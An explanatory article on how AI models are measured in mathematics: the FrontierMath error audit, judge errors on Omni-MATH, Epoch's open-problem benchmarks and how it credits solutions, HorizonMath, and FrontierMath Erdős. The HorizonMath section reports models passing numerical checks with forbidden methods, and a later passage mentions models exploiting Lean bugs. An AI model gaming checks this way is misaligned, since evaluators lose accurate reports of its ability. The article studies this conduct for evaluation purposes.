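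He extended the curves to get from 57% to a cap. More runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent might add 7 points if the two never solved the same new problem. He had no curves for the other models, so he assumed that more runs of them would together add as much as more runs of ChatGPT Agent, another 6 points. The total is 70%, but he expected the true figure to be lower because his assumptions were generous. He then set aside 10% of the problems as probably faulty, which left 20% that were sound but likely out of reach.

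The study also suggested a way to interpret later scores. A new model has become more reliable if its gains come from problems that some model had already solved at least once, and it can do something new if they come from problems that no model had solved. Epoch AI could apply this to Tier 4 in January 2026. Earlier models had together solved 13 problems, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those and four others, so most of its record score reflected reliability.

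A later experiment supports the idea that models come to solve regularly what they first solve only occasionally. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 research-level questions that 49 mathematicians wrote in spring 2026. GPT-5.5 solved 44 of them in a single attempt and 75 when it had 20 attempts at each. By September the best new models solved 91 in a single attempt, though they had web search and code execution, which GPT-5.5 had lacked in its single attempt. The pattern has exceptions. Weaker models had solved two of the questions in May with 20 attempts, but every model that tried those two once in September failed.

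### From 7% to 42%

Burnham's 10% figure for faulty problems was meant to be cautious. At launch, Besiroglu and colleagues reported an error rate of about 5% based on second reviews, and Burnham later gave the launch estimate as 7%. Epoch corrected errors as it found them, and by October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid but wanted to complete a human review before releasing new scores. Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June and listed the changes in its changelog.

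| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Corrected or removed | 128 (43%) | 19 (38%) | 147 (42%) |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

A third of 350 is about 117, so the final count was higher than the one in May. If most of the AI's flags had been false alarms, human review should have lowered the count.

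Tier 4, the hardest tier, had no more errors than the rest, but its errors were harder to fix. Epoch removed 37% of the faulty problems in Tier 4, compared with 4% in Tiers 1–3. Each Tier 4 problem grew out of a research project, so when a step in that research fails, there may be no closely related question with a known answer.

### What was wrong, and why reviewers missed it

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter that announced version 2, calls the errors "small but critical". Burnham had earlier listed what Epoch counted as an error: a fatal ambiguity in the question, or a fault in the answer key or the script that checks submissions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) sorts the invalid questions in other tests in much the same way. Its example of a grading fault is a program that accepts "4" and rejects "4.00".

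Three repairs that Epoch AI made in January 2026, before the audit, show how such errors work:

- On one Tier 4 problem the grader was at fault. GPT-5 Pro and four versions or settings of GPT-5.2 had all answered correctly without getting the point.
- On another Tier 4 problem the question itself was wrong. Epoch corrected it and gave it again to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved it.
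- One of the public sample problems also had a mistake in its wording. Several models had given the right answer to the question as printed, 281,718,171,540, which was not the question the writer had in mind.

Reviewers could miss errors like these because checking an answer independently means solving the problem, which can take days. Reading the writer's solution is much quicker, but a reader who follows someone else's argument tends to accept its assumptions too. Stump and colleagues report that several mathematicians in Leipzig discovered mistakes in their own questions only when they had to write out a full solution.

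The early models' low scores did not reveal the errors either. *Fantastic Bugs* looks for suspect questions with a statistic called tetrachoric correlation, which measures whether models that get one question right also tend to get another right. An expert then reviews any question whose results don't fit the rest of the test. The method needs a good mix of right and wrong answers, but in 2024 every model failed almost every FrontierMath problem. A correct answer marked wrong because of a faulty key looked the same as a wrong answer. Secrecy probably made the errors harder to find, because outsiders could examine only 12 of the 350 problems.

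The 5% from the launch therefore measured how many errors a second human reviewer would find, which turned out to be a small part of the total. Epoch said at the time that the 5% was comparable to the error rate in ImageNet, a collection of labelled images. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's account of the audit, applies the comparison to the 42% instead, which makes the errors look more ordinary than they were.

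### A ceiling in the answer key

If a test's answer key contains errors, scores stop rising before they reach 100%, and the plateau looks like a limit of the models. We can compare Burnham's count with the audit's to see whether that happened here. This comparison is an inference from the two sets of figures, not a finding by Epoch.

The private part of Tiers 1–3 shrank from 290 problems to 285, so all five removed problems were private. If all 123 corrected problems were private too, then 128 of the 290 had errors and 162, or 56%, were sound. If the corrected problems included all ten public ones, then 172 of the private problems, or 59%, were sound. By October 2025 models had solved 165 problems, about as many as were sound.

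The match could be a coincidence, because an error doesn't always cost a model the point. A model may work out what a badly worded question was supposed to ask. Models solved 165 problems, but only 162 are sound, so at least three faulty problems must have earned a model a point, and the true number could be much larger. The share of the plateau that came from the answer key depends on that number.

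| Faulty problems that models had "solved" anyway | Sound problems solved by October 2025 | Faulty problems among the 125 never solved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 128 (2%) | 162 of 162 (100%) | 125 (100%) |
| 32 of 128 (25%) | 133 of 162 (82%) | 96 (77%) |
| 73 of 128 (57%) | 92 of 162 (57%) | 55 (44%) |

The bottom row shows the case where errors did not affect a problem's chance of being solved. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's report in June that scores were higher across the board on the corrected test. The upper rows are probably closer to the truth. If so, seven or more of the ten problems in Burnham's check were probably faulty, and most of the 1,000 extra attempts were on problems for which a correct solution might have received no credit.

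A version 1 score well above 56% would have ruled out this explanation, but Epoch announced none that high on Tiers 1–3. The record in March 2026 was GPT-5.4 Pro's 50%, or about 145 problems. If all its correct answers were to sound problems, it solved 90% of the sound ones. This is only weak support, since a score below the ceiling is little evidence of where the ceiling is.

Fable 5's score on version 2 is better evidence. The Anthropic model scored 87% on Tiers 1–3, solving about 248 of 285 problems. Even if it solved all 162 problems that Epoch left unchanged, it must have solved at least 86 of the 123 corrected ones. So most of the faulty problems were not especially hard once Epoch had corrected them. But Fable 5 was much stronger than GPT-5, so its success doesn't show that GPT-5 would have solved the same problems in October.

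Errors in the answer key can't fully explain GPT-5's plateau. The model levelled off at 46%, ten points under the ceiling, and left at least 28 sound problems unsolved after 32 attempts. But a cap "below 50%" of the whole test could mean a cap just below 90% of the sound problems, which would be a much stronger result. The share of problems that were sound but out of reach, which Burnham put at 20%, may have been close to zero for all the models taken together.

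His own data left room for an error rate much higher than 10%. The share of problems with errors that block credit could be anywhere from 0 to 43%, because it can't exceed the share that nobody has solved, which was 43% in October 2025. The choice of 10% was based on the reviews that had missed most of the errors.

### GPT-5.5 before and after

The clearest comparison of one model on both versions is OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Tier 4. Digital Applied, drawing on a secondary leaderboard, reports that its score rose from 35.4% before the correction to 72.5% after, and attributes the increase to correct answers no longer being marked wrong. That explanation is largely right but, judging by the counts, probably incomplete.

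A score of 35.4% on 48 problems means 17 correct answers. If GPT-5.5 had failed all seven problems that Epoch then removed, its score would have risen to 17/41, or 41%. If it had also failed all 12 problems that Epoch corrected, then solved them all after the correction, its score would have reached 29/41, or 71%. Correcting the benchmark alone could not have raised the score further, and the reported score is slightly higher.

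A score of 12 out of 12 is unlikely for a model that had solved 17 of the 29 problems that needed no correction. The model probably also did better on some of those 29 in the new run, since results vary from run to run, as GPT-5 Pro's did.

The score of Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician rose from 48% to 75.6%, or from 23 correct answers to 31. Solving eight of the 12 corrected problems would have been enough to add those eight answers, so the repairs could easily account for the whole rise. Digital Applied warns that the 48% result came without the limits on computation that applied to other models.

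Tier 4 also had a false ceiling of about 60%, because 19 of its 48 private problems were faulty, leaving 29 sound ones. No model exceeded that ceiling on version 1, where the highest score was the AI co-mathematician's 48%. Part of the jump from 48% in May to Fable 5's 88% in June came from a stronger model, but a perfect mathematician might have scored only about 60% in May.

### Omni-MATH-2

Unlike FrontierMath, some tests accept free-text answers and use a language model to judge them, which can introduce other errors. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) examined both the questions and the judge of Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 Olympiad-level problems collected from contest pages and a web forum. The best models were scoring around 85% on it.

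A mathematician read every question twice. In the audit, 647 questions (14.6%) were edited and 247 were tagged as unsuitable for ordinary marking, 115 of these because they asked for a proof. Most of the faults were visible in the questions themselves, unlike those in FrontierMath. Some problems had lost their diagrams when they were copied from the web. When GPT-5 was given a question about the perimeter of a missing figure, it asked for the figure, and the judge marked this wrong. GPT-5 objected in this way to 28 of the 61 problems that should have had an image. One of the study's two judges marked all 28 objections wrong, and the other marked 27 wrong.

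The two judges were Omni-Judge, which came with the benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. They disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers on the cleaned problems. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements, set aside those that stemmed from errors in the dataset, and found Omni-Judge wrong in 96.4% of the rest. When it was wrong, it had usually failed to recognise that two expressions were equal. For one problem, the answer on file was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and GPT-5 gave n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. For n = 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and 20/3 rounded up is also 7. The two expressions are equal for every n, but Omni-Judge marked GPT-5's answer wrong.

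Fourteen of the 100 disagreements exposed faults in the dataset that the two readings had missed. One problem asked for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The answer key listed four pairs, none containing a number above 3. But (9, 2) also works, since 17 divides 85, and GPT-5's more general answer was correct. Ballon and colleagues had not set out to check the answer key, so Omni-MATH probably contains more errors of this kind. The rate of 14 in 100 doesn't apply to the whole dataset, because errors are more likely to turn up where two judges disagree.

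### Why the ranking survived

Epoch AI reported that models ranked similarly on both versions of FrontierMath, although their scores rose. Simple arithmetic explains how a test can be so wrong about levels and still roughly right about order. Suppose that a share e of the problems can never earn a point and that a model solves a share a of the others. Its score is then

s = (1 − e) × a

and every model's score shrinks by the same factor. With e = 0.44, the figure for private Tiers 1–3, a model that solves 52% of the sound problems scores 29%, and one that solves 87% scores 49%. The better model still comes out ahead, but a gap of 35 points has become 20. Faulty problems therefore make it harder to tell good models apart, even when they leave the order alone.

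The formula assumes that errors hurt all models equally, but on other tests they haven't. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check six physics benchmarks. On one, PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol came last of three models with 26.5%, behind Fable 5 with 39.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 46.5%. After the correction it came first with 90.2%, and the other two were within three points of it. The original marking program gave no credit for P/(3√6) when the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. With a program like that, a model that writes its formulas differently from the key loses far more points than an equally able model that writes them the same way.

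The choice of judge had a similar effect on Omni-MATH. Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place when GPT-5 mini graded the answers. On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge scored individual models anywhere from 12 points lower to 4 points higher than GPT-5 mini did.

FrontierMath's answer format leaves less room for differences of style, and its errors lay more in the mathematics. A wrong integer in the answer key takes one point from every model that solves the problem and doesn't affect models that couldn't have solved it. Such errors lower the strongest models' scores the most in absolute terms, so they hide progress most at the top of the table.

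### Correcting a test with the models that take it

Epoch needed AI to find most of the errors, and the audit then raised the scores of AI models. One danger in such an audit is that reviewers may look hardest at the questions a model got wrong. For example, a model might answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, with a fifth of the questions faulty both among those it got right and among those it got wrong. If reviewers remove every faulty question, the model has 48 correct out of 80, which is still 60%. If they check only the questions it got wrong, they remove eight, and the score rises to 60 out of 92, or 65%, although the model hasn't changed.

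The physics audit is open to this objection. On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. In a set of 100 undergraduate questions, the model failed 22 this way, and the auditors removed 18 of those as faulty. They didn't examine the other 78, and the model may have been wrongly marked correct on some of them. This bias can't account for a rise from 26.5% to 90.2%, but it could explain a good part of the smaller rise on the undergraduate questions, from 83% to 92%. Epoch's AI-assisted review covered all four tiers, which should reduce the bias, though a reviewing model is still more likely to flag a question when its own answer differs from the key than when both contain the same mistake.

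The other danger is that corrections move the answer key towards the models' answers. In the Leipzig project, an AI review flagged 16 possible faults, which led to 12 mostly minor revisions and three removals. Stump and colleagues then changed four more answers during the later test runs. Three of the new answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's and one did not. The question writers made these decisions, and the fourth case suggests that they weren't simply deferring to the model. The three matching changes had little effect on GPT-5.5 Pro's score, since they account for at most three of the 88 questions it solved. In a benchmark with errors in 42% of its problems, changing answers to match a model's could distort the scores far more.

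Human review is a safeguard only if the reviewers can check the answers themselves. In Ballon and colleagues' Omni-MATH study, the two mathematicians consulted a panel of five language models to confirm harder answers, and three of those five were among the models being graded.

Agreement between rival developers' models is some evidence against an answer key that favours one company's mistakes. Such a key would lower the others' scores, but Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 87.0% and 87.7% on the corrected Tiers 1–3, in figures that Digital Applied collected. Two models could still misread a question in the same way, but they are unlikely to reach the same large integer through unrelated mistakes. In September, GPT-6 Astra matched the key on 40 of 41 private Tier 4 problems, so at most one of the key's answers to those problems can still be wrong, unless Astra and the key share a mistake.

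## FrontierMath: Open Problems and its tiers of significance

FrontierMath's four difficulty tiers contain only problems whose answers somebody already knew. In January 2026, Epoch AI released a pilot of a second benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, with 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Each comes with a verifier that can check a proposed solution. Epoch ranks these problems by significance instead of difficulty. By mid-September, AI had helped solve at least four of them, and Epoch had several times revised which problems counted and who deserved credit.

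### Hard to find, cheap to check

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) form one of order 4. If you multiply two different rows position by position and add up the results, you always get zero. In matrix notation the condition is

HHᵀ = nI

where n is the number of rows, Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix.

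Apart from orders 1 and 2, the order of a Hadamard matrix must be a multiple of 4, and mathematicians conjecture that every multiple of 4 works. Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026) report in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* that the smallest unsettled order was 268 in 1977, 428 in 1985, and then 668 for about twenty years. Epoch added order 668 to the benchmark in February 2026.

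For this problem the verifier has to do three things:

1. Confirm that the grid has 668 rows of 668 entries.
2. Confirm that each of the 446,224 entries is 1 or −1.
3. Take each of the 222,778 pairs of rows, multiply them position by position and confirm that the sum is zero.

That takes about 150 million multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do quickly. Finding the matrix is much harder, because there are 2 to the power of 446,224 possible grids. Mathematicians narrow the search by building the grid from a few short sequences. Even so, the design that eventually worked leaves 664 signs to choose, which gives about 10²⁰⁰ combinations.

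On 12 August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and two collaborators posted Hadamard matrices for order 668 and the eleven other unsettled orders below 2000. Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, describes checking the result on a phone by asking OpenAI's Codex for 20 lines of Python. The post didn't explain how the matrices were found, which Nechita considers the one convincing complaint about it. Egan and colleagues confirmed all twelve matrices and worked out their structure from the signs of the entries alone. While doing so, they constructed matrices for sixteen more orders.

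Other problems in the benchmark allow only a weaker check. Some ask for a construction that works for every whole number n, which no finite test can confirm. The solver submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on values of n that have no known construction and are too large for a brute-force search. Epoch also considers factoring very large integers within a time limit a suitable task. Experts believe this is impossible without a general breakthrough, so success would be strong evidence of one, but not proof. Epoch tests its verifiers on easier variants with known solutions, and a mathematician has to confirm each success before it counts.

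### Ranking by significance

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four significance tiers. The examples in the last column come from the pilot.

| Tier | What a solution would mean | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | The problem is at least 10 years old and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It connects to broader questions but is no priority for a large research programme. | A family of graphs that improves a bound in Ramsey theory |
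| Solid Result | A strong researcher would be happy if their median output were of this calibre, but few people outside the subfield would engage with it. | Surfaces of a certain type with arbitrarily many singular points |
| Major Advance | The median person in a broad area such as number theory would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution. | A polynomial whose symmetries form the group M23 |
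| Breakthrough | The median mathematician in any area would want to know. It could be one of the year's best results. | An algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number one |

In the pilot, the mathematician who contributed a problem also rated it. For the full release in July 2026, Epoch had an editorial board review the submissions. Its members were Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto and Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis. When more than one tier seemed plausible, Epoch chose the lower one, because it would be "disappointing" to downgrade a problem after someone had solved it.

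A problem in a high tier isn't necessarily hard. Contributors to the pilot guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would need to have an even chance of success, and their answers ranged from a few weeks to ten years. They warned that these guesses might be no better than noise. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them in titles and abstracts. From 1975 to 2025, mathematicians solved about 1% a year of both the top ten problems and those ranked 101st to 300th. Since May 2026 the rate has been far higher, but it still doesn't fall steadily with rank. If the same is true of Epoch's tiers, a solved Major Advance is better evidence of what AI has contributed to mathematics than of how able it is.

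### Why there is no percentage score

Epoch publishes solutions, which later models could look up, so it retires each solved problem and doesn't give systems percentage scores. The benchmark can show that AI has solved a problem of a given significance, but not that one model is 10 points better than another.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the set as "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions. Laboratories announce the problems their models solve, and a stable list shows what remains unsolved. Epoch runs new models four times on each problem, with a million tokens of output per run and access to Python, a command line and web search. In June it stopped displaying failed attempts on its website, so outsiders can see which problems have been solved but not how many attempts each model needed.

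The list itself has not been very stable either, as the change log that Epoch AI keeps makes plain.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reason Epoch gave |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Added two problems, including the Hadamard matrix | – |
| 5 March | Removed one problem | No solution would be publishable in its own right |
| 31 July | Expanded the set to 50 problems | – |
| 31 July | Removed the knot problem and one about a surface with many singularities | The verifiers would not recognise correct solutions reliably enough |
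| 31 July | Removed a problem on Ramsey-style hypergraphs | Below the minimum notability, in hindsight |
| 11 August | Credited M23 to humans | AI had not unambiguously supplied the core ideas |
| 12 August | Credited the Hadamard matrix to AI, provisionally | The report credited three people and Claude |
| August or September | Removed a problem on Littlewood–Richardson coefficients | Any counterexample might be too large to check |
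| 16 September | Introduced the label "human + AI" | AI had been instrumental in several solutions but had not worked alone |

The knot problem was the pilot's example of a Breakthrough, and M23 was its example of a Major Advance. Neither was still an open target by mid-August.

The four solved problems come from at least three tiers. The hypergraph problem was in the Moderately Interesting tier and M23 was in the Major Advance tier. In July, David Turturean, working mainly with GPT-5.6 Pro, solved a problem in the Solid Result tier by finding an explicit description of the 2-adic absolute Galois group, an object from number theory. He completed the proof with David Roe, who had proposed the problem. The question dated from 1982, but Roe had expected the main difficulty to be that the answer would be messy. The fourth is the Hadamard matrix problem. How many of the four count as AI successes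 depends on two decisions by Epoch, one about notability and one about credit.

### The demotion of the hypergraph problem

A hypergraph is a set of points together with some groups of those points. For any selection of groups, you can count the points that lie in exactly one of them. The problem asks for a hypergraph with as many points as possible in which every point belongs to at least one group and this count never exceeds n.

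For n = 20, mathematicians knew that the maximum was between 64 and 71 points. Checking a hypergraph with 20 groups is easy, since it takes about a million selections, but finding one is much harder. Will Brian of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, who contributed the problem, calculated in Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* that even for n = 15 and 45 points, a well-designed search would have about 10¹⁶³ candidates. The full version of the problem was to find an algorithm that beats the known lower bound by a constant factor.

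Brian and Paul Larson posed the question in 2019 and tried several times to answer it without success. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, which Brian confirmed. Epoch's later tests count against one reader's comment that the people finding the right prompts deserved the credit. Epoch gave other models four attempts each in its standard harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each solved the problem twice, Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once, and three older or weaker models failed every time. Epoch removed the problem from the benchmark on 31 July.

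There is a good case that Epoch changed its criteria after the fact. It had called the pilot "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness of a set of math problems". It had also listed in advance five reasons for discounting a future AI solution, and later finding the problem uninteresting was not among them. The five were heavy human involvement, an existing result that already contained most of the solution, a huge conventional computer search, a faulty verifier, and AI being unusually good at checkable problems.

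Brian, who knew the problem best, had predicted that a solution would appear in a standard specialist journal and would probably lead to new questions. After seeing the model's work, he called it "an exciting solution to a problem I find very interesting" and planned to publish it.

Epoch's change log records two problems that it removed for lack of notability, and AI had produced solutions to both. Epoch removed no unsolved problems for that reason. If it reviews solved problems more strictly than unsolved ones, its count of AI successes will tend to fall even when every decision is fair. An audit that checks only the questions a model got wrong has the opposite bias.

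The July definitions support the view that removing the hypergraph problem was an honest correction. A Moderately Interesting problem must be at least ten years old, and two independent teams must have worked on it. The hypergraph problem was seven years old, and most of the recorded work on it came from Brian, Larson and two students at Brian's university. It would have failed the new standard even if no AI model had worked on it. A contributor is also likely to find his own problem interesting, so three outside mathematicians are probably better judges of a whole collection. Keeping a weak problem would have made AI solutions in the lowest tier less meaningful. Epoch also announced the removal publicly.

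This is better described as a change of standard, because in January Epoch already knew the problem's age and roughly who had worked on it, and the solution changed neither. The new standard may well be the right one for choosing future problems, but it doesn't undo what GPT-5.4 Pro achieved under the old one. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* (2026) has since formalized the argument in Lean. A comparison of AI's record in January and September should either include this problem or apply the July definitions to every problem in the pilot.

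### Who solved M23

One problem in the benchmark was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose Galois group is M23. A polynomial's Galois group consists of the rearrangements of its roots that preserve every algebraic relation between them. A polynomial of degree 23 normally has 23 different roots, and for most such polynomials the group contains all 2.6 × 10²² possible rearrangements. M23 contains only 10,200,960. It is one of the 26 "sporadic" groups, and mathematicians had found suitable polynomials for the other 25 in the 1980s.

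In *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q*, Huang, Jackson and colleagues (2026) found a polynomial with rational coefficients whose Galois group is M23. The standard method works when exactly one curve has the required symmetry. In the 86 cases they calculated, the number of such curves was never one. The smallest positive number was seven, so they computed those seven curves to 40 digits. One could be described with rational numbers alone, though all seven might have been expected to be algebraically tied together, which would have ruled this out. They still have no conceptual explanation for why that curve is separate from the other six. The polynomial they derived from it fits in a short paragraph, and standard algebra software certified its Galois group.

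AI had contributed to the reasoning, but the authors could not say exactly how much. One said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. Another said people had made some of the most important decisions. At the time, Epoch credited AI only for completely autonomous work, so it marked the problem as solved by humans.

The next day Epoch marked the Hadamard matrix as solved by AI, although three people had worked on it with Claude. The two decisions are hard to reconcile under that rule. Most likely, they differed because the M23 authors had described their own part, while the Hadamard team had said almost nothing about its method. Epoch relied heavily on what authors said, so AI gets more credit when the people involved say less. But Epoch called the Hadamard decision provisional and promised to revise it if the team reported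 a larger human contribution.

The "human + AI" label of 16 September was meant for such cases, where AI was instrumental in a solution but did not work alone. *A computational framework for multidimensional loop-cocyclic Hadamard matrices* (2026) cites Epoch's page that month as provisionally showing an AI–human collaboration, so Epoch had given the Hadamard matrix a similar status by then.

When an analysis must credit either humans or AI, Epoch recommends counting these joint solutions as AI's, reasoning that people would probably not have solved such problems without it. If M23 carries the new label, this raises AI's total of Major Advances by one without any new mathematics. Epoch's reasoning is plausible for M23, which had resisted many attempts since the 1980s. But Huang and colleagues also describe other mathematicians' algorithm for computing curves of this kind numerically as essential,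 and a label with two names leaves out that contribution.

### Missing proofs and impossible problems

Verifiers are best suited to problems that ask for a mathematical object. In the board's commentary in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Romik points out that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, could qualify for the benchmark but a proof could not. Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, so the benchmark cannot include one of AI's greatest results in mathematics.

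Epoch also worried that AI might be unusually good at finding objects, in which case the benchmark would overstate AI's general ability. Romik expected AI's breakthroughs to lean heavily towards counterexamples and rare objects for at least a year. The results since then don't show that. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, or 21%. Binder finds that explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of AI's solutions to well-known problems, compared with a quarter of people's over the previous decade. These are shares of successes, so they don't give AI's success rate on each kind of problem, but they suggest that the benchmark's larger fault is leaving out most of what AI can now do.

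Asking for proofs in Lean would widen the choice of problems. Epoch decided against it because some problems are hard to state in Lean, a model might understand a proof but fail to formalise it, and models might exploit bugs in Lean. Bloom hoped that someone would build a Lean-based counterpart, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the one that he and a colleague built soon afterwards.

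Some of the problems probably have no solution of the required form, either because the object doesn't exist or because it is too large for the verifier. Epoch roughly estimates that this applies to at least 10% of the problems and probably less than 40%. In a set of 50, that would be 5 to 20 problems, so even a perfect mathematician might solve only 30 to 45. One problem amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, and mathematicians have no firm consensus on whether that conjecture is true. Litt concludes that nobody will ever know when the benchmark is saturated. Epoch could repair FrontierMath's answer key by rechecking the mathematics, but finding the highest possible score on Open Problems would require settling every remaining problem.

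OpenAI is the only organisation that has bought access to the verifiers. This matters less than its access to the original FrontierMath solutions did, because there are no solutions to leak. But a verifier lets a company generate thousands of attempts and automatically pick out a correct one, and it could also serve as a training signal. Access helps more when a verifier needs specialised mathematical software than when anyone could write one, as with Hadamard matrices. The team that found the Hadamard matrix of order 668 included a researcher from Anthropic, which has not bought access. Epoch offers access to any buyer and requires buyers to report successes.

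### HorizonMath

Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) present HorizonMath, a rival benchmark with freely available verifiers, in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*. It is a public set of 113 problems, ten of which already have solutions and serve as a calibration set. The other 103 are unsolved and fall into three levels: problems that known techniques could probably solve, problems that need significant new insights, and problems whose solutions would be major breakthroughs. The levels therefore mix difficulty with significance, and Wang and colleagues say the levels are not objective.

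HorizonMath has three kinds of task. Some ask for an object that nobody has found, such as three 10 × 10 Latin squares with a special relationship to one another. Others ask for an improvement on the best published bound. The most common kind asks for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only compute approximately. One of these numbers is an integral equal to about 1.77425, for which GPT-5.4 Pro found the formula

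Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits. For formulas in general the verifier compares up to 20 digits, which is strong evidence but not a proof.

A program can also produce the right digits without finding a formula, for instance by evaluating the integral numerically. HorizonMath therefore uses a language model to reject answers that rely on forbidden methods. The last column of the table shows how many answers passed the numerical check but broke the rules.

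| Model | Calibration problems solved (of 10) | Unsolved problems solved (of 103) | Right number, forbidden method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 7 | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Without this filter, GPT-5.4 Pro would have scored 45% on the whole set instead of 7%. The filter uses a language model as a judge and can make mistakes in both directions, which can affect the scores. Experts checked the six new solutions, three from the easiest unsolved level and three from the middle one.

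GPT-5.6 Sol Max missed three of the ten calibration problems, which people had already solved, so its failures on the other 103 can't all be blamed on problems with no solution. Because every model is tested on the same 113 problems, HorizonMath can report a percentage for each model, which Epoch's benchmark can't. But Wang and colleagues have published the six new solutions, so models trained since then may have seen them and could match them without discovering anything. Epoch avoids this problem by retiring its solved problems.

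## FrontierMath Erdős: open conjectures on a fixed budget

A program can check a Hadamard matrix, but most open problems call for a proof of a general statement. Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark for such problems, on 1 September 2026. It consists of 68 unsolved conjectures written in Lean. A model gets one attempt at each, with $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove it. The best of the first five models solved two. All 68 conjectures come from a larger collection that AI developers and hobbyists were already using as an unofficial scoreboard, with confusing results.

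### An accidental scoreboard

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who posed problems in papers and letters throughout his life, often with a cash prize attached. Thomas Bloom launched a website in 2023 to track which ones had been solved. By August 2026 it listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them open, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) explains why the list suited AI developers. Most of the problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do better than in other fields. The problems also vary so much in difficulty that even a modest model might solve one. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford told the magazine that laboratories realised the list "could effectively be a benchmark".

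One weakness was that "open" meant only that Bloom's site recorded no solution. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that in autumn 2025 GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. That Christmas, Kevin Barreto announced that problem 333 was, he believed, the first Erdős problem solved by a language model alone. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that problem 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 Olympiad selection test. It also describes problem 728, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026, as open but minor, and within reach of known methods.

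The mathematician Terence Tao keeps a public wiki of AI's contributions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted its entries up to the end of June and found fewer for AI working alone than for literature searches, collaborations with people, or writing known proofs in Lean.

Bloom's more basic objection to using his site as a benchmark was that the problems differ hugely in difficulty, importance and how much effort anyone had spent on them. Many of those that AI solved had been forgotten until the website revived them, and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. A simple count gives each of these the same weight as problem 90, the unit distance conjecture, which specialists had worked on for decades before an OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom name only two other AI solutions of similar standing, to problems 146 and 183.

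The count also left out failures. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* cites Tao's estimate that AI succeeded on only 1 to 2% of Erdős problems, mostly the easier ones.

### Nine out of 353

Google DeepMind has twice published the number of problems its systems attempted along with the number they solved. In January 2026 its researchers reported running Gemini on 700 problems marked open. Gemini produced four new solutions and found nine old ones that people had forgotten. In May, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) described a run on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had written in Lean by then. The system, AlphaProof Nexus, drafts a proof in Lean, reads the error messages and tries again for up to 3,000 rounds. It resolved nine statements, or 2.5%.

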